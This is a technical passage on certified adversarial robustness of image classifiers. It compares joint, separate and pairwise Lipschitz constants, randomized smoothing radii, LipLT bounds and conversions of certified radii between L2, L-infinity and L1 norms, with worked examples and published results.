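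Any function t(x) added to every logit has this effect to some degree, even though it cancels in every margin. If its Lipschitz constant is c, it can add up to c to every K_i and up to √K · c to L. The cross-entropy loss doesn't penalise t, because softmax cancels it too.

Subtracting the mean logit from every logit removes the term:

F̃_i(x) = F_i(x) − (F_1(x) + … + F_K(x)) / K.

For example, suppose ten logits have gradients 0.8 · u + 0.6 · v_i, where u and all the v_i are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The 0.8 · u is common to every class, and only the 0.6 · v_i tells the classes apart. For a margin of 1:

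| | Original logits | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Largest per-class constant | 1 | 0.57 |
| Joint constant | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Radius from separate bounds | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Radius from the joint bound | 0.27 | 1.18 |
| Radius from pairwise constants | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The joint bound goes from the worst of the three to exact, and the classifier gives the same answers as before.

Subtracting the mean from every logit never raises the joint L2 constant, because it projects the logit vector orthogonally onto the vectors whose entries sum to zero, and an orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector. Subtracting any other function h(x) from every logit can't give a lower constant, because subtracting the mean afterwards gives the same F̃ and doesn't raise the constant.

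With separate bounds, however, subtracting the mean logit can shrink the certified radius. Suppose three logits have gradients u, −u and −u, where u is a unit vector. The mean gradient is −u/3, so the subtraction changes the gradients to 4/3 · u, −2/3 · u and −2/3 · u. The largest per-class constant rises from 1 to 4/3, which reduces margin/(2 · K_max) by a quarter. The radii with and without the subtraction are both valid, so a program can compute both and keep the larger.

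In a network that ends in a linear layer, subtracting the mean from the logits is equivalent to subtracting that layer's average weight row from every row and its average bias from every bias. The program must then recompute the bounds from the new weights. Treating the subtraction as an extra layer and multiplying the old joint bound by that layer's spectral norm leaves the bound unchanged, because the norm is 1.

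With two classes, subtracting the mean logit leaves (F_1 − F_2)/2 and its negative. These change by equal and opposite amounts, as in the 180° case, so the separate, joint and pairwise certificates all give the same radius.

### Randomized smoothing as a per-class certificate

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, seems to rest on a different principle, but its radius is also a margin divided by 2K. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and that the base classifier returns the winning class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The certified L2 radius is

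(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a shorter proof based on what they call a nonlinear Lipschitz property of the smoothed classifier.

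The formula can be read as a per-class certificate if each class has the score s_i(x) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_i(x)). Because Φ⁻¹ is increasing, the class with the most votes also has the largest score. Each score has an L2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the base classifier returns class i everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and nowhere on the other, then p_i(x) = Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance from x to the boundary, counted as negative on the far side. In that case s_i(x) = d, which changes by at most 1 per unit of movement. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other region with the same starting probability can gain or lose probability faster. So K_A = K_B = 1, and margin/(K_A + K_B) equals the smoothing radius.

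If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the scores are 0.42 and −0.64, and the radius is half their difference, 0.53.

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the two scores are always equal and opposite. When A's score falls, B's rises by the same amount, so adding the two Lipschitz constants doesn't loosen the bound. The radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which for a flat boundary is the exact distance d.

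With more classes, votes that A loses may go to a third class instead of B, and the true radius may then be larger than the formula gives. But p_A and p_B alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because a base classifier could return A on one side of a strip, B on the other and various other classes inside it. Moving straight across the strip toward B's side then lowers A's score and raises B's, both at the maximum possible rate.

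Without the transformation by Φ⁻¹, the certified radius is smaller. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) bounds the smoothed probabilities directly, with a per-class constant K = 1/(σ√(2π)) and a joint constant L = 1/(σ√π), so 2K and √2 · L both equal about 0.80/σ. In the example with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, this gives a radius of 0.7 × 0.5/0.80 = 0.44 instead of 0.53. The radius shrinks because a single constant has to cover the fastest change in the probabilities, which occurs near one half, even though they change more slowly near zero and one.

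A smoothed network's Lipschitz bound becomes smaller if the network under the noise has a known Lipschitz constant. At the best noise level for a given network, the bound is about 21% below what either the noise or the network's own constant provides alone, which makes the radius about 26% larger. Delattre and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network whose constant is at most 5, computing every radius as margin/(√2 · L). At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 27.2% from the network's own constant, 28.2% from the smoothing bound and 39.1% from the combined bound. Unlike a plain Lipschitz certificate, the combined one is not certain to hold, and it took 0.9 seconds per image instead of 0.004.

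Most work on smoothing uses a simpler radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), even with many classes. This treats all the other classes as one class with probability 1 − p_A. The simpler radius is never larger than the one computed from both p_A and p_B, and it certifies nothing once p_A falls to one half. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29. Delattre and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet images. The radii agreed at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.6 the simpler radius was zero while the full one was positive, because heavy noise spreads the votes over many classes.

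The simpler radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), has a statistical advantage, though. A program can only estimate the probabilities from samples, and this radius needs a confidence bound for just one of them. The full formula needs bounds that hold for all the classes together, because any rival could be the true runner-up. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Delattre, Caillon and colleagues show that dividing the permitted error rate between only the top two classes is a mistake. Dividing it among all 1,000 ImageNet classes is safe but makes every bound looser. They instead use a first batch of samples to merge the rarely chosen classes into one group, then divide the error rate among the few groups that remain. This merging is valid because a group's probability is at least that of any class in it.

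## Constants for the difference between two logits

A pairwise constant bounds the difference between two logits directly, so terms common to both logits cancel and don't loosen the bound. This is easy in a network that ends in a linear layer, since the subtraction involves only two rows of that layer's weight matrix.

### Subtracting two rows of the last layer

Write the network as F(x) = W · h(x) + b. Here h(x) is the list of numbers that enters the last layer, usually called the features. W is the last layer's weight matrix, with one row w_i for each class, and b contains the biases. Then

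F_y(x) − F_j(x) = (w_y − w_j) · h(x) + b_y − b_j.

Let M be an L2 Lipschitz bound for the feature map h, such as the product of the spectral norms of all the layers but the last. A perturbation δ moves the features by at most M · ‖δ‖₂, so it changes the difference by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ · M · ‖δ‖₂. This gives the pairwise constant

L_yj = M · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂,

and the certified radius is the smallest value of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj over all rivals j. Tsuzuku and colleagues state this as their Proposition 2 and credit the idea to Hein and Andriushchenko and to Weng and colleagues.

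For a given M, this radius is never smaller than the one from the joint bound M · ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. The difference of two rows is w_y − w_j = Wᵀ(e_y − e_j), and the vector e_y − e_j has length √2. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, so

M · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ ≤ √2 · M · ‖W‖.

The right-hand side is the denominator of the joint certificate. The matching result for separate bounds follows from the triangle inequality, ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ ≤ ‖w_y‖₂ + ‖w_j‖₂.

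The pairwise and joint denominators are equal if the rows of W are orthonormal, because every difference between two rows then has length √2 and ‖W‖ is 1.

The proof compares bounds that use the same M, but a joint bound computed more tightly can be smaller than a pairwise constant based on a loose M. Suppose h(x) = (x_1, 10 · x_2) and the last layer ignores the second feature. Then M is 10, and every pairwise constant is ten times too large. A program that analysed the whole network at once could find the true joint constant, ‖W‖, and √2 · ‖W‖ may well be less than 10 · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂. Both bounds are valid, so the program can use the smaller one for each pair.

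### A three-class example

Suppose the feature map is 1-Lipschitz, so M = 1, and the features of some input are (1, 0). The last layer has three rows.

| Class | Row | Bias | Logit | Margin of class 1 over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 1.2 | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 0.8 |

The classifier predicts class 1, and class 2 is the runner-up.

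The joint bound uses the spectral norm of W, which is the square root of the larger eigenvalue of WᵀW. That matrix has rows (2.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and its larger eigenvalue is 2.737, so the spectral norm is 1.654 and the denominator is √2 × 1.654 = 2.34. For separate bounds, each row of W has length 1, so the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2 for both rivals. For pairwise constants, w_1 − w_2 = (0.2, −0.6) has length 0.632, and w_1 − w_3 = (2, 0) has length 2.

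| Certificate | Radius against class 2 | Radius against class 3 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bound | 0.5/2.34 = 0.214 | 0.8/2.34 = 0.342 | 0.214 |
| Separate bounds | 0.5/2 = 0.25 | 0.8/2 = 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise constants | 0.5/0.632 = 0.79 | 0.8/2 = 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the feature map is the identity, 0.40 is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The perturbation (−0.4, 0) moves the input to (0.6, 0), where the logits are 0.6, 0.18 and 0.6, so classes 1 and 3 tie. The other two certificates are valid but cover only about half that distance.

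Classes 1 and 2 have similar rows, so their logits mostly move together, and the input must change a lot before the two logits are equal. The nearest tie is at (0.75, 0.75), which is 0.79 away. Class 3 has a lower logit than class 2 at the input, but its row is the opposite of class 1's, so its logit rises as fast as the logit of class 1 falls. The margin over class 3 is 1.6 times the margin over class 2, but the pairwise constant is 3.2 times as large, so class 3 determines the radius.

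A program that checked only the runner-up would therefore return 0.79, which is too large. Moving the input by 0.5 to (0.5, 0) gives the logits 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, and the prediction changes to class 3. Checking only the runner-up is safe with a joint bound, because every rival then has the same denominator and the smallest margin gives the smallest ratio. With pairwise constants, the program has to check every rival or, if it has only the runner-up's margin, divide that margin by the largest pairwise constant of the predicted class, which gives 0.5/2 = 0.25 in the example.

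Subtracting the mean logit from every logit raises the joint radius from 0.214 to 0.225 and the separate radius from 0.25 to 0.35. Both remain below the pairwise radius, which stays at 0.40.

### The last layer loses nothing

The logits are linear in the features, so the radius in feature space is exact. It is the smallest value of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ over the rival classes j, and the features can move that far in any direction before the prediction can change. Dividing this radius by M converts it to a distance in the input.

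Any remaining looseness comes from the feature map. It may stretch distances by less than M near this input, or in the direction that shrinks the margin. The nearest tie may also lie at a feature vector that no input produces, such as one with negative entries when the features come out of a ReLU layer.

### Pairwise constants in GloRo

GloRo networks abstain when they can't certify a prediction, and Leino and colleagues give a pairwise version of the rule. They define a margin Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes, which is another name for the pairwise constant, but don't specify how to compute it. The extra output becomes the largest value of F_j(x) + ε · L_yj over the rival classes j. They prove in Theorem 4 that whenever the network doesn't abstain, the prediction stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around x.

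In the three-class example at ε = 0.39, the extra output is 0.2 + 0.39 × 2 = 0.98. This is less than the winning logit of 1, so the network predicts class 1. The version with separate bounds gives 0.5 + 0.39 × 2 = 1.28, which exceeds 1, so the network abstains.

Leino and colleagues also use the pairwise version to argue that global constants are enough in principle. They prove that if local constants certify a radius of ε at every point in a finite set, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constants certify the same radius there. To build this classifier, they assign every input to the class of its nearest point in the set. The logit of that class is the input's distance to the resulting decision boundary, divided by ε, and all other logits are zero.

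Every pairwise constant of this classifier is at most 1/ε, so the certified radius at each point is the point's full distance to the boundary, which is more than ε. Bounding the two logits separately would give a constant of 2/ε and certify only half that distance, which might be less than ε. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and Leino and colleagues note that training may not find it.

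### Last-layer normalization

Pairwise constants make it possible to train 1-Lipschitz networks without requiring the last layer to be orthogonal. Many of these networks consist of layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of the gradient during backpropagation. Other 1-Lipschitz layers can shrink the gradient until the early layers barely learn. The rows of an orthogonal last layer have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The joint constant of the whole network is then 1, and the radius is margin/√2.

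Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that this constraint hinders learning when there are many classes. Suppose training needs to raise one class's logit on an image. The length of that class's row is fixed, so only its direction can change, and all the other rows then have to turn to stay perpendicular to it. This can erase what the layer had learned about the other classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each row has to be perpendicular to 99 others.

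Their remedy is to require a 1-Lipschitz network only up to the features, leave the last layer free and certify with

min over j ≠ y of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂.

This is the basic pairwise certificate with M = 1. When they trained networks this way, the rows often became long and the certificates small. They attribute the small certificates to the long rows, but scaling up the last layer leaves every radius unchanged. More likely, longer rows let training lower the loss without moving the features of different classes further apart.

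Singla and colleagues therefore divide each row by its length before computing the logits, a procedure they call last-layer normalization. The rows still have length 1, but they can point in any direction. For two rows at an angle θ, the pairwise constant is 2 · sin(θ/2), which ranges from 0 to 2. Perpendicular rows give √2 ≈ 1.414. Allowing any direction can't make the constants much larger overall, because the root mean square of the pairwise distances between 100 unit vectors is at most 1.421.

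They tested the change on CIFAR-100 with eight networks of 5 to 40 layers, leaving the rest of each network as it was. The table shows three of these networks.

| Layers | Last layer | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | orthogonal | 42.7% | 27.9% | 10.0% |
| 5 | normalized | 45.9% | 31.9% | 13.2% |
| 15 | orthogonal | 42.9% | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| 15 | normalized | 47.7% | 33.5% | 13.8% |
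| 40 | orthogonal | 41.8% | 28.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | normalized | 42.9% | 29.7% | 12.0% |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose in all eight networks, by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points. The gain was largest with 15 layers and smallest with 40. On CIFAR-10, where each row has to be perpendicular to only nine others, Singla and colleagues saw no significant gain and left the procedure out of their main experiments.

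These gains come from training with fewer constraints, not from a tighter certificate for the same network. With perpendicular unit rows, every ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ is √2, so the orthogonal networks' certificate, margin/√2, is already the pairwise one. Clean accuracy also rose, by 1.1 to 4.8 points, and the gap between clean and certified accuracy at 36/255 changed by at most 1.3 points in any network. But the pairwise certificate makes the free rows usable, because a joint certificate would have to divide the margin by √2 times the matrix's spectral norm, and that norm can reach 10 with 100 unit rows.

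### Carrying the difference through earlier layers

The basic method subtracts the two rows to get w_y − w_j but then multiplies by M, which is the same for every pair and often loose if it is a product of spectral norms. LipLT, the bounding method of Fazlyab and colleagues, reduces this looseness by propagating w_y − w_j back through the earlier layers.

It starts by splitting each ReLU into two parts:

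ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The first part is linear, and the second is nonlinear but never changes by more than half as much as z. Control theorists call this kind of split a loop transformation, hence the "LT". It works for any activation function whose slope stays between two known limits. The layer product uses only the upper limit on the slope, which is 1 for ReLU. The split also uses the lower limit, which is 0 because ReLU never decreases.

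Take a network with one hidden layer, F(x) = W_1 · ReLU(W_0 · x), with the biases left out. After the split, the linear parts of the two layers merge into the single matrix W_1W_0, and the joint bound becomes

½ · ‖W_1W_0‖ + ½ · ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_0‖.

This is never more than the layer product ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_0‖, because the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. For a pair of classes, we replace W_1 with the single row v = w_y − w_j:

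L_yj = ½ · ‖vW_0‖ + ½ · ‖v‖ · ‖W_0‖.

For example, suppose the first layer multiplies the first input by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, and the last layer has rows (3, 1) and (3, 0). Both logits depend strongly on the first input, but in the same way, so their difference is ReLU(x_2), whose true Lipschitz constant is 1.

| How the bound is computed | Denominator |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, layer product | 24.6 |
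| Joint bound, layer product | 24.3 |
| Pairwise constant, layer product | 4 |
| Pairwise constant, LipLT | 2.5 |
| True constant of the difference | 1 |

Subtracting the rows gives v = (0, 1), which removes the shared dependence on the first input. The layer product still multiplies by 4, although v has zero weight on the feature that the first layer stretches. Since vW_0 = (0, 1) has length 1, half of the LipLT bound is right, but the other half still contains the 4.

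With more layers, LipLT considers every way of cutting the chain of weight matrices into blocks of neighbouring layers. For each way, multiply the matrices within each block, take the spectral norm of each block, and multiply these norms together. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network without skip connections, their bound is the average of the results. With three matrices, it is

¼ · (‖W_2W_1W_0‖ + ‖W_2W_1‖ · ‖W_0‖ + ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1W_0‖ + ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_0‖).

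The last term is the ordinary layer product and no other term is larger, so the average can't exceed it. Their Proposition 4 extends this result to networks with skip connections. Because the layer product is always one of the terms, LipLT can improve on it by a factor of at most 2ⁿ in a network with n ReLU layers.

For a pair of classes, the row v again replaces the last matrix in every term. Each term is then at most √2 times the matching term of the joint bound, so LipLT's pairwise certificate is never worse than its joint certificate.

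### What the constants cost

The constant for "cat" and "dog" is the same as for "dog" and "cat", so K classes need K(K−1)/2 constants. The basic method computes M once and then only needs the lengths of the row differences. One matrix product gives all these lengths, because ‖w_y − w_j‖² = ‖w_y‖² + ‖w_j‖² − 2 w_y · w_j. For 1,000 classes, the 499,500 constants take up about two megabytes. Like any global bound, they only need to be computed once, after training. Certifying an image then takes one subtraction and one division for each rival class.

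LipLT needs more computation for each pair, but the pairs share most of it because only the terms that involve the last layer differ. To compute these terms, the program passes the vector e_y − e_j backward through the network and records its length after each layer. This directly gives the norm of every block that contains v, without the repeated passes needed for the spectral norm of a full matrix.

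The weights change at every training step, and so do all the constants. Fazlyab and colleagues recomputed all 45 constants for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, has 19,900, which they found too many, so they used LipLT only for M and multiplied M by ‖w_y − w_j‖₂.

They also suggest computing constants only for pairs of classes that occur in the current batch of training images. This omits rival classes with no image in the batch, any of which could determine the radius. That may be good enough for a training signal, but a certificate must account for every rival class.

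### How much pairwise constants gain in practice

Few published experiments isolate the choice of constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed their radii with Proposition 2 alone, so their results don't show how much it improved on the joint bound. The most direct evidence comes from Fazlyab and colleagues, who computed all three denominators with LipLT on their own trained networks and averaged each one over all pairs of classes.

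| Test set | Pairwise constant | Separate bounds, added | √2 times the joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.1 | 212.7 | 419.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.3 | 18.3 | 23.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.5 | 14.8 | 60.4 |

Pairwise constants are about half the joint denominator on CIFAR-10 and less than a sixth of it on the other two datasets. The comparison favours pairwise constants because the training method directly encourages them to be small but does nothing to shrink terms that cancel when one logit is subtracted from another. An average over pairs also doesn't directly determine the radii, since each radius depends on a single competing class.

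Using LipLT instead of the layer product gives a separate gain. On the MNIST network, the average pairwise constant from the layer product is 266.1, about four times the LipLT value. At a radius of 1.58, pairwise constants from the layer product certify barely 1% of the test images, while the reported certified accuracy with LipLT is 63.4%.

Fazlyab and colleagues also trained separate CIFAR-10 networks with each kind of constant in a loss that rewards large certified radii. They tried both the minimum over rival classes and a smooth approximation of it. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

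| Constant used | LipLT, smooth minimum | LipLT, exact minimum | Layer product, smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 64.2% | 62.6% | 54.7% |
| Separate | 56.5% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| Joint | 63.2% | 61.8% | 53.8% |

Pairwise constants give the best result in every column, but they beat the joint bound by only 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. Each result comes from a single random seed. Changing the number of iterations used to estimate spectral norms during training moved the best result between 63.3% and 64.2%, a range about as large as the gain from pairwise constants. Replacing the layer product with LipLT gained more than nine points with either pairwise or joint constants.

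The small advantage of pairwise constants over the joint bound is consistent with the large differences between the average constants. Those averages describe networks trained with pairwise constants, whereas here each network could adapt to the constant in its own loss. Training with a joint bound favors removing whatever the logits share, which leaves less for pairwise constants to cancel. Adaptation may not explain all the results, though, because separate bounds did worst in every column even though their average denominators are smaller than the joint ones on all three test sets. A cleaner test would certify the same images with all three constants on one trained network.

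## Converting a radius between the L2 and L-infinity norms

A proof that covers every perturbation up to some L2 size also covers every sufficiently small L-infinity perturbation, and vice versa. Converting the radius takes at most one division and no further access to the network. However, the converted radius must hold for every classifier with the original radius, so for most classifiers it is smaller than a direct calculation would give.

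Both conversions follow from one inequality. For a perturbation δ made up of d numbers,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞.

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the d squared entries. That sum is at least the square of the largest entry in absolute value, which gives the left-hand inequality, and at most d times that square, which gives the right-hand one.

Suppose an input has a certified L2 radius of r. If ‖δ‖_∞ is less than r/√d, then ‖δ‖₂ is less than r and the prediction doesn't change, so r/√d is a certified L-infinity radius. In the other direction, a perturbation with an L2 norm below r also has an L-infinity norm below r, so a certified L-infinity radius of r is also a certified L2 radius of r. The conversion applies to the final radius, so it doesn't depend on which constant was in the denominator or whether that constant came with a factor such as √2.

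| Starting radius | Input | √d | Converted radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 in L2 | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.65/255 in L-infinity |
| 36/255 in L2 | ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528 | 388 | 0.09/255 in L-infinity |
| 1 in L2 | ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels | 388 | 0.66/255 in L-infinity |
| 8/255 in L-infinity | either | not needed | 8/255 in L2 |

An L-infinity radius of 0.65/255 is less than one step of a colour value. Ordinary image files store colour values in whole steps of 1/255, so any two different images are at least 1/255 apart in L-infinity, and the converted certificate covers no stored image except the original. The L2 certificate it came from covers many more images, including every image in which up to 1,295 colour values change by one step each.

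To certify a chosen L-infinity radius through L2, we multiply by √d instead. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity radius of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.4347, and 8/255 requires 1.739. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) calculates these radii for randomized smoothing, where this conversion is common. The largest L2 radius usually tested on CIFAR-10 is 108/255. The radius of 0.4347, or 110.9/255, is just above it, and 1.739 is about four times as large. The best network of Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at 108/255 in L2, so it has at least that accuracy at 1.95/255 in L-infinity.

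The same factor applies when converting between L1 and L2, because the L1 norm is at most √d times the L2 norm. Singla and colleagues give this as their reason for not comparing their results with a method that certifies in L1. On CIFAR-10, an L1 radius of 4 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.072, about half of 36/255.

### When the loss is real

Converting an L2 radius to L-infinity and back returns r/√d instead of r. On CIFAR-10, 36/255 comes back as 0.65/255.

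Neither step can be improved without more information about the classifier. Suppose a linear score gives every pixel the same weight and the input is at an L2 distance of r from the boundary. The shortest path to the boundary changes every pixel by r/√d, so the L-infinity distance is exactly r/√d. If the score instead depends on a single pixel, the shortest path changes only that pixel, and the distance is r in both norms.

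Most linear scores lie between these extremes. For a margin m and a gradient a, the exact radii are m/‖a‖₂ in L2 and m/‖a‖₁ in L-infinity, so the L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by

ρ = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₂.

This ratio measures how widely the gradient is spread across the image. It is 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero weight, √k if k pixels have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, and √d if all d weights are equal. The signs of the weights don't affect it.

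The earlier four-pixel example had the gradient (2, −1, 0, 2), with ρ = 5/3, √d = 2, and radii of 0.3 in L2 and 0.18 in L-infinity. Converting the L2 radius to L-infinity gives 0.15, which is too small by a factor of 1.2. Converting the L-infinity radius to L2 gives 0.18, which is too small by a factor of 1.67. These two factors multiply to √d for every linear score, because the first conversion loses a factor of √d/ρ and the second a factor of ρ. A dense gradient makes the conversion to L-infinity nearly exact and the conversion to L2 very loose, and a sparse gradient does the opposite.

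Here are the true L-infinity radii of linear scores that all have an L2 radius of 36/255.

| Weights | ρ on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity radius on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| one nonzero weight | 1 | 36/255 | 36/255 |
| 100 equal nonzero weights | 10 | 3.6/255 | 3.6/255 |
| independent Gaussian weights | 44.2 | 0.81/255 | 0.12/255 |
| equal weights on all pixels | 55.4 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |

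Gaussian weights shrink the radius nearly as much as equal weights do. The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its root mean square, so ρ is about 0.80 · √d. For a gradient without much structure, then, most of the reduction in radius reflects the classifier's actual vulnerability to small changes spread over the whole image, and a better proof would not give a much larger L-infinity radius. The conversion badly understates the radius only if the gradient is concentrated on a small share of the pixels.

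For a network, measuring ρ at x doesn't justify a larger radius, because the certificate needs a bound on the gradient's L1 norm throughout the ball. Such a bound can take a lot of computation. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows how to use the gradient of a smoothed classifier, but estimating the gradient's L1 norm requires a number of samples proportional to d. The paper calls this impractical and keeps the 1/√d conversion, except in a CIFAR-10 demonstration that uses 4,000,000 noisy samples instead of the usual 200,000.

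With exact Lipschitz constants in both norms, the direct L-infinity radius is never smaller than the converted one, since ‖a‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖a‖₂ for every gradient a. With layer-by-layer bounds, the direct radius can be smaller. For example, a 4 × 4 orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/2 or −1/2 can be its own inverse, in which case two layers that each apply it have a combined true constant of 1 in either norm. Each layer has an L2 constant of 1 and an L-infinity constant of 2, so multiplying the L-infinity constants gives a bound of 4. Multiplying the L2 constants and converting gives 1 × 1 × √4 = 2, which doubles the certified radius.

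Attacks give indirect evidence of how dense the gradients of real networks are. In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network with an L2 limit of 0.83, and the resulting perturbations had an average L-infinity norm of 0.075. For any vector, ρ is at least the L2 norm divided by the L-infinity norm, so ρ for these perturbations averaged at least 11. If they roughly follow the gradient, the √d conversion understates the L-infinity radius by a factor of about five at most. On a network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the average L-infinity norm rose to 0.200, which reduces the lower bound on ρ to about 4. The gradients may have become sparser, because such training favors a small L1 gradient norm, but a lower bound on ρ can't confirm this.

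### Equal volume is not a guarantee

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) set the standard test radius of 36/255 by matching volumes rather than using the conversion above, so that the L2 ball would have about the same volume as an L-infinity ball of radius 2/255. The rule multiplies the L-infinity radius by √(d/π), and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) later used it. On MNIST it turns 0.1 into 1.58, the other standard radius. On CIFAR-10 it gives 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixel positions. If d is 3,072, the number of colour values, it gives 62.5/255.

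The rule is also only approximate. According to Araujo and colleagues, the exact ratio of the radii at equal volume is

(2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) ≈ √(2d/(πe)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For d = 3,072 the ratio is about 27, while √(d/π) is about 31. A difference of 16% in the radius may seem minor, but volume grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius, so the ball from the approximate rule has more than 10^200 times the volume of the exact one.

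For a guarantee, the L2 ball must contain the whole L-infinity ball, so its radius must be √d ≈ 55 times as large. This is because the L-infinity ball is a cube, and its corners are √d times as far from the centre as its faces. An L2 ball of equal volume has only 27 times the cube's radius, and nearly all of the cube lies outside it. If the cube's radius is 1, a random point in the cube is about √(d/3) = 32 from the centre, and a typical point in the L2 ball has about 120 coordinates with absolute value above 1. Araujo and colleagues prove that the fraction of volume shared by these two balls tends to zero as d grows.

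A certificate at 36/255 in L2 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.65/255. That is about a third of 2/255, so the certificate does not establish robustness at 2/255 in L-infinity.

The vanishing overlap doesn't show that robustness fails to carry over, either. Araujo and colleagues treat the overlap as the probability that a defence against one norm stops an attack in the other, which assumes that adversarial examples are spread evenly through the ball. They acknowledge that real ones need not be. An attack searches for a single adversarial example, and whether one exists depends little on the share of the volume around it. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained on L-infinity attacks kept 43% accuracy under such attacks and 37% under L2 attacks within a ball of equal volume, while an ordinary network fell to 0% under both.

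A network certified as robust in one norm can fail certification in another, even when attacks suggest that it is robust in both. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested an MNIST network trained for provable L-infinity robustness. At an L-infinity radius of 0.1, verification software proved that its error was at most 4.4%. At an L2 radius of 0.3, only 2.8% of the images were either misclassified already or successfully attacked, but the software couldn't certify any of the images.

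### Combining constants in two norms

Lipschitz bounds in two norms can together certify more than the two separate balls. The most useful pair is L1 and L-infinity, because L2 lies between them. Let A and B be Lipschitz bounds for F_y − F_j with inputs measured in L1 and L-infinity, respectively. For a margin m over class j, they give the radii r₁ = m/A and r_∞ = m/B.

Now split a perturbation into two parts, δ = s + t, and move the input first to x + s and then to x + s + t. The first step shrinks the margin by at most A · ‖s‖₁, and the second by at most B · ‖t‖_∞. The margin therefore stays positive if

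‖s‖₁ / r₁ + ‖t‖_∞ / r_∞ < 1.

The perturbations that can be split this way fill the interior of the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set containing both. With several rival classes, r₁ and r_∞ are the certified radii, each the minimum over all the rivals, so the condition protects against every rival at once.

For example, if r₁ = 1 and r_∞ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, raising one colour value by 0.45 uses up at most 45% of the margin, and then raising all 3,072 values by 0.0045 uses up at most another 45%. The prediction does not change, although the combined perturbation has an L1 norm of about 14 and an L-infinity norm of about 0.45, far outside both balls.

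To find an L2 radius, we can bound the gradient. For any vector a,

‖a‖₂² = a₁² + … + a_d² ≤ ‖a‖_∞ · ‖a‖₁,

because each square is at most |a_i| times the largest entry. The L-infinity norm of the gradient is at most A, and its L1 norm is at most B. (If A or B is a loose bound, replace it with the exact constant first, which can only increase the radius.) The L2 constant is thus at most √(A · B), and the certified L2 radius is at least

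m / √(A · B) = √(r₁ · r_∞).

With r₁ = 1 and r_∞ = 0.01, the guaranteed L2 radius is 0.1. These two radii alone can't guarantee more. For example, a linear score with a margin of 1 and 100 weights equal to 1 has Lipschitz constants of 1 in L1, 100 in L-infinity and 10 in L2, so its exact radii are 1, 0.01 and 0.1.

| What we know | L2 radius on CIFAR-10 | L2 radius on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity radius 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
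| L1 radius 1 | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
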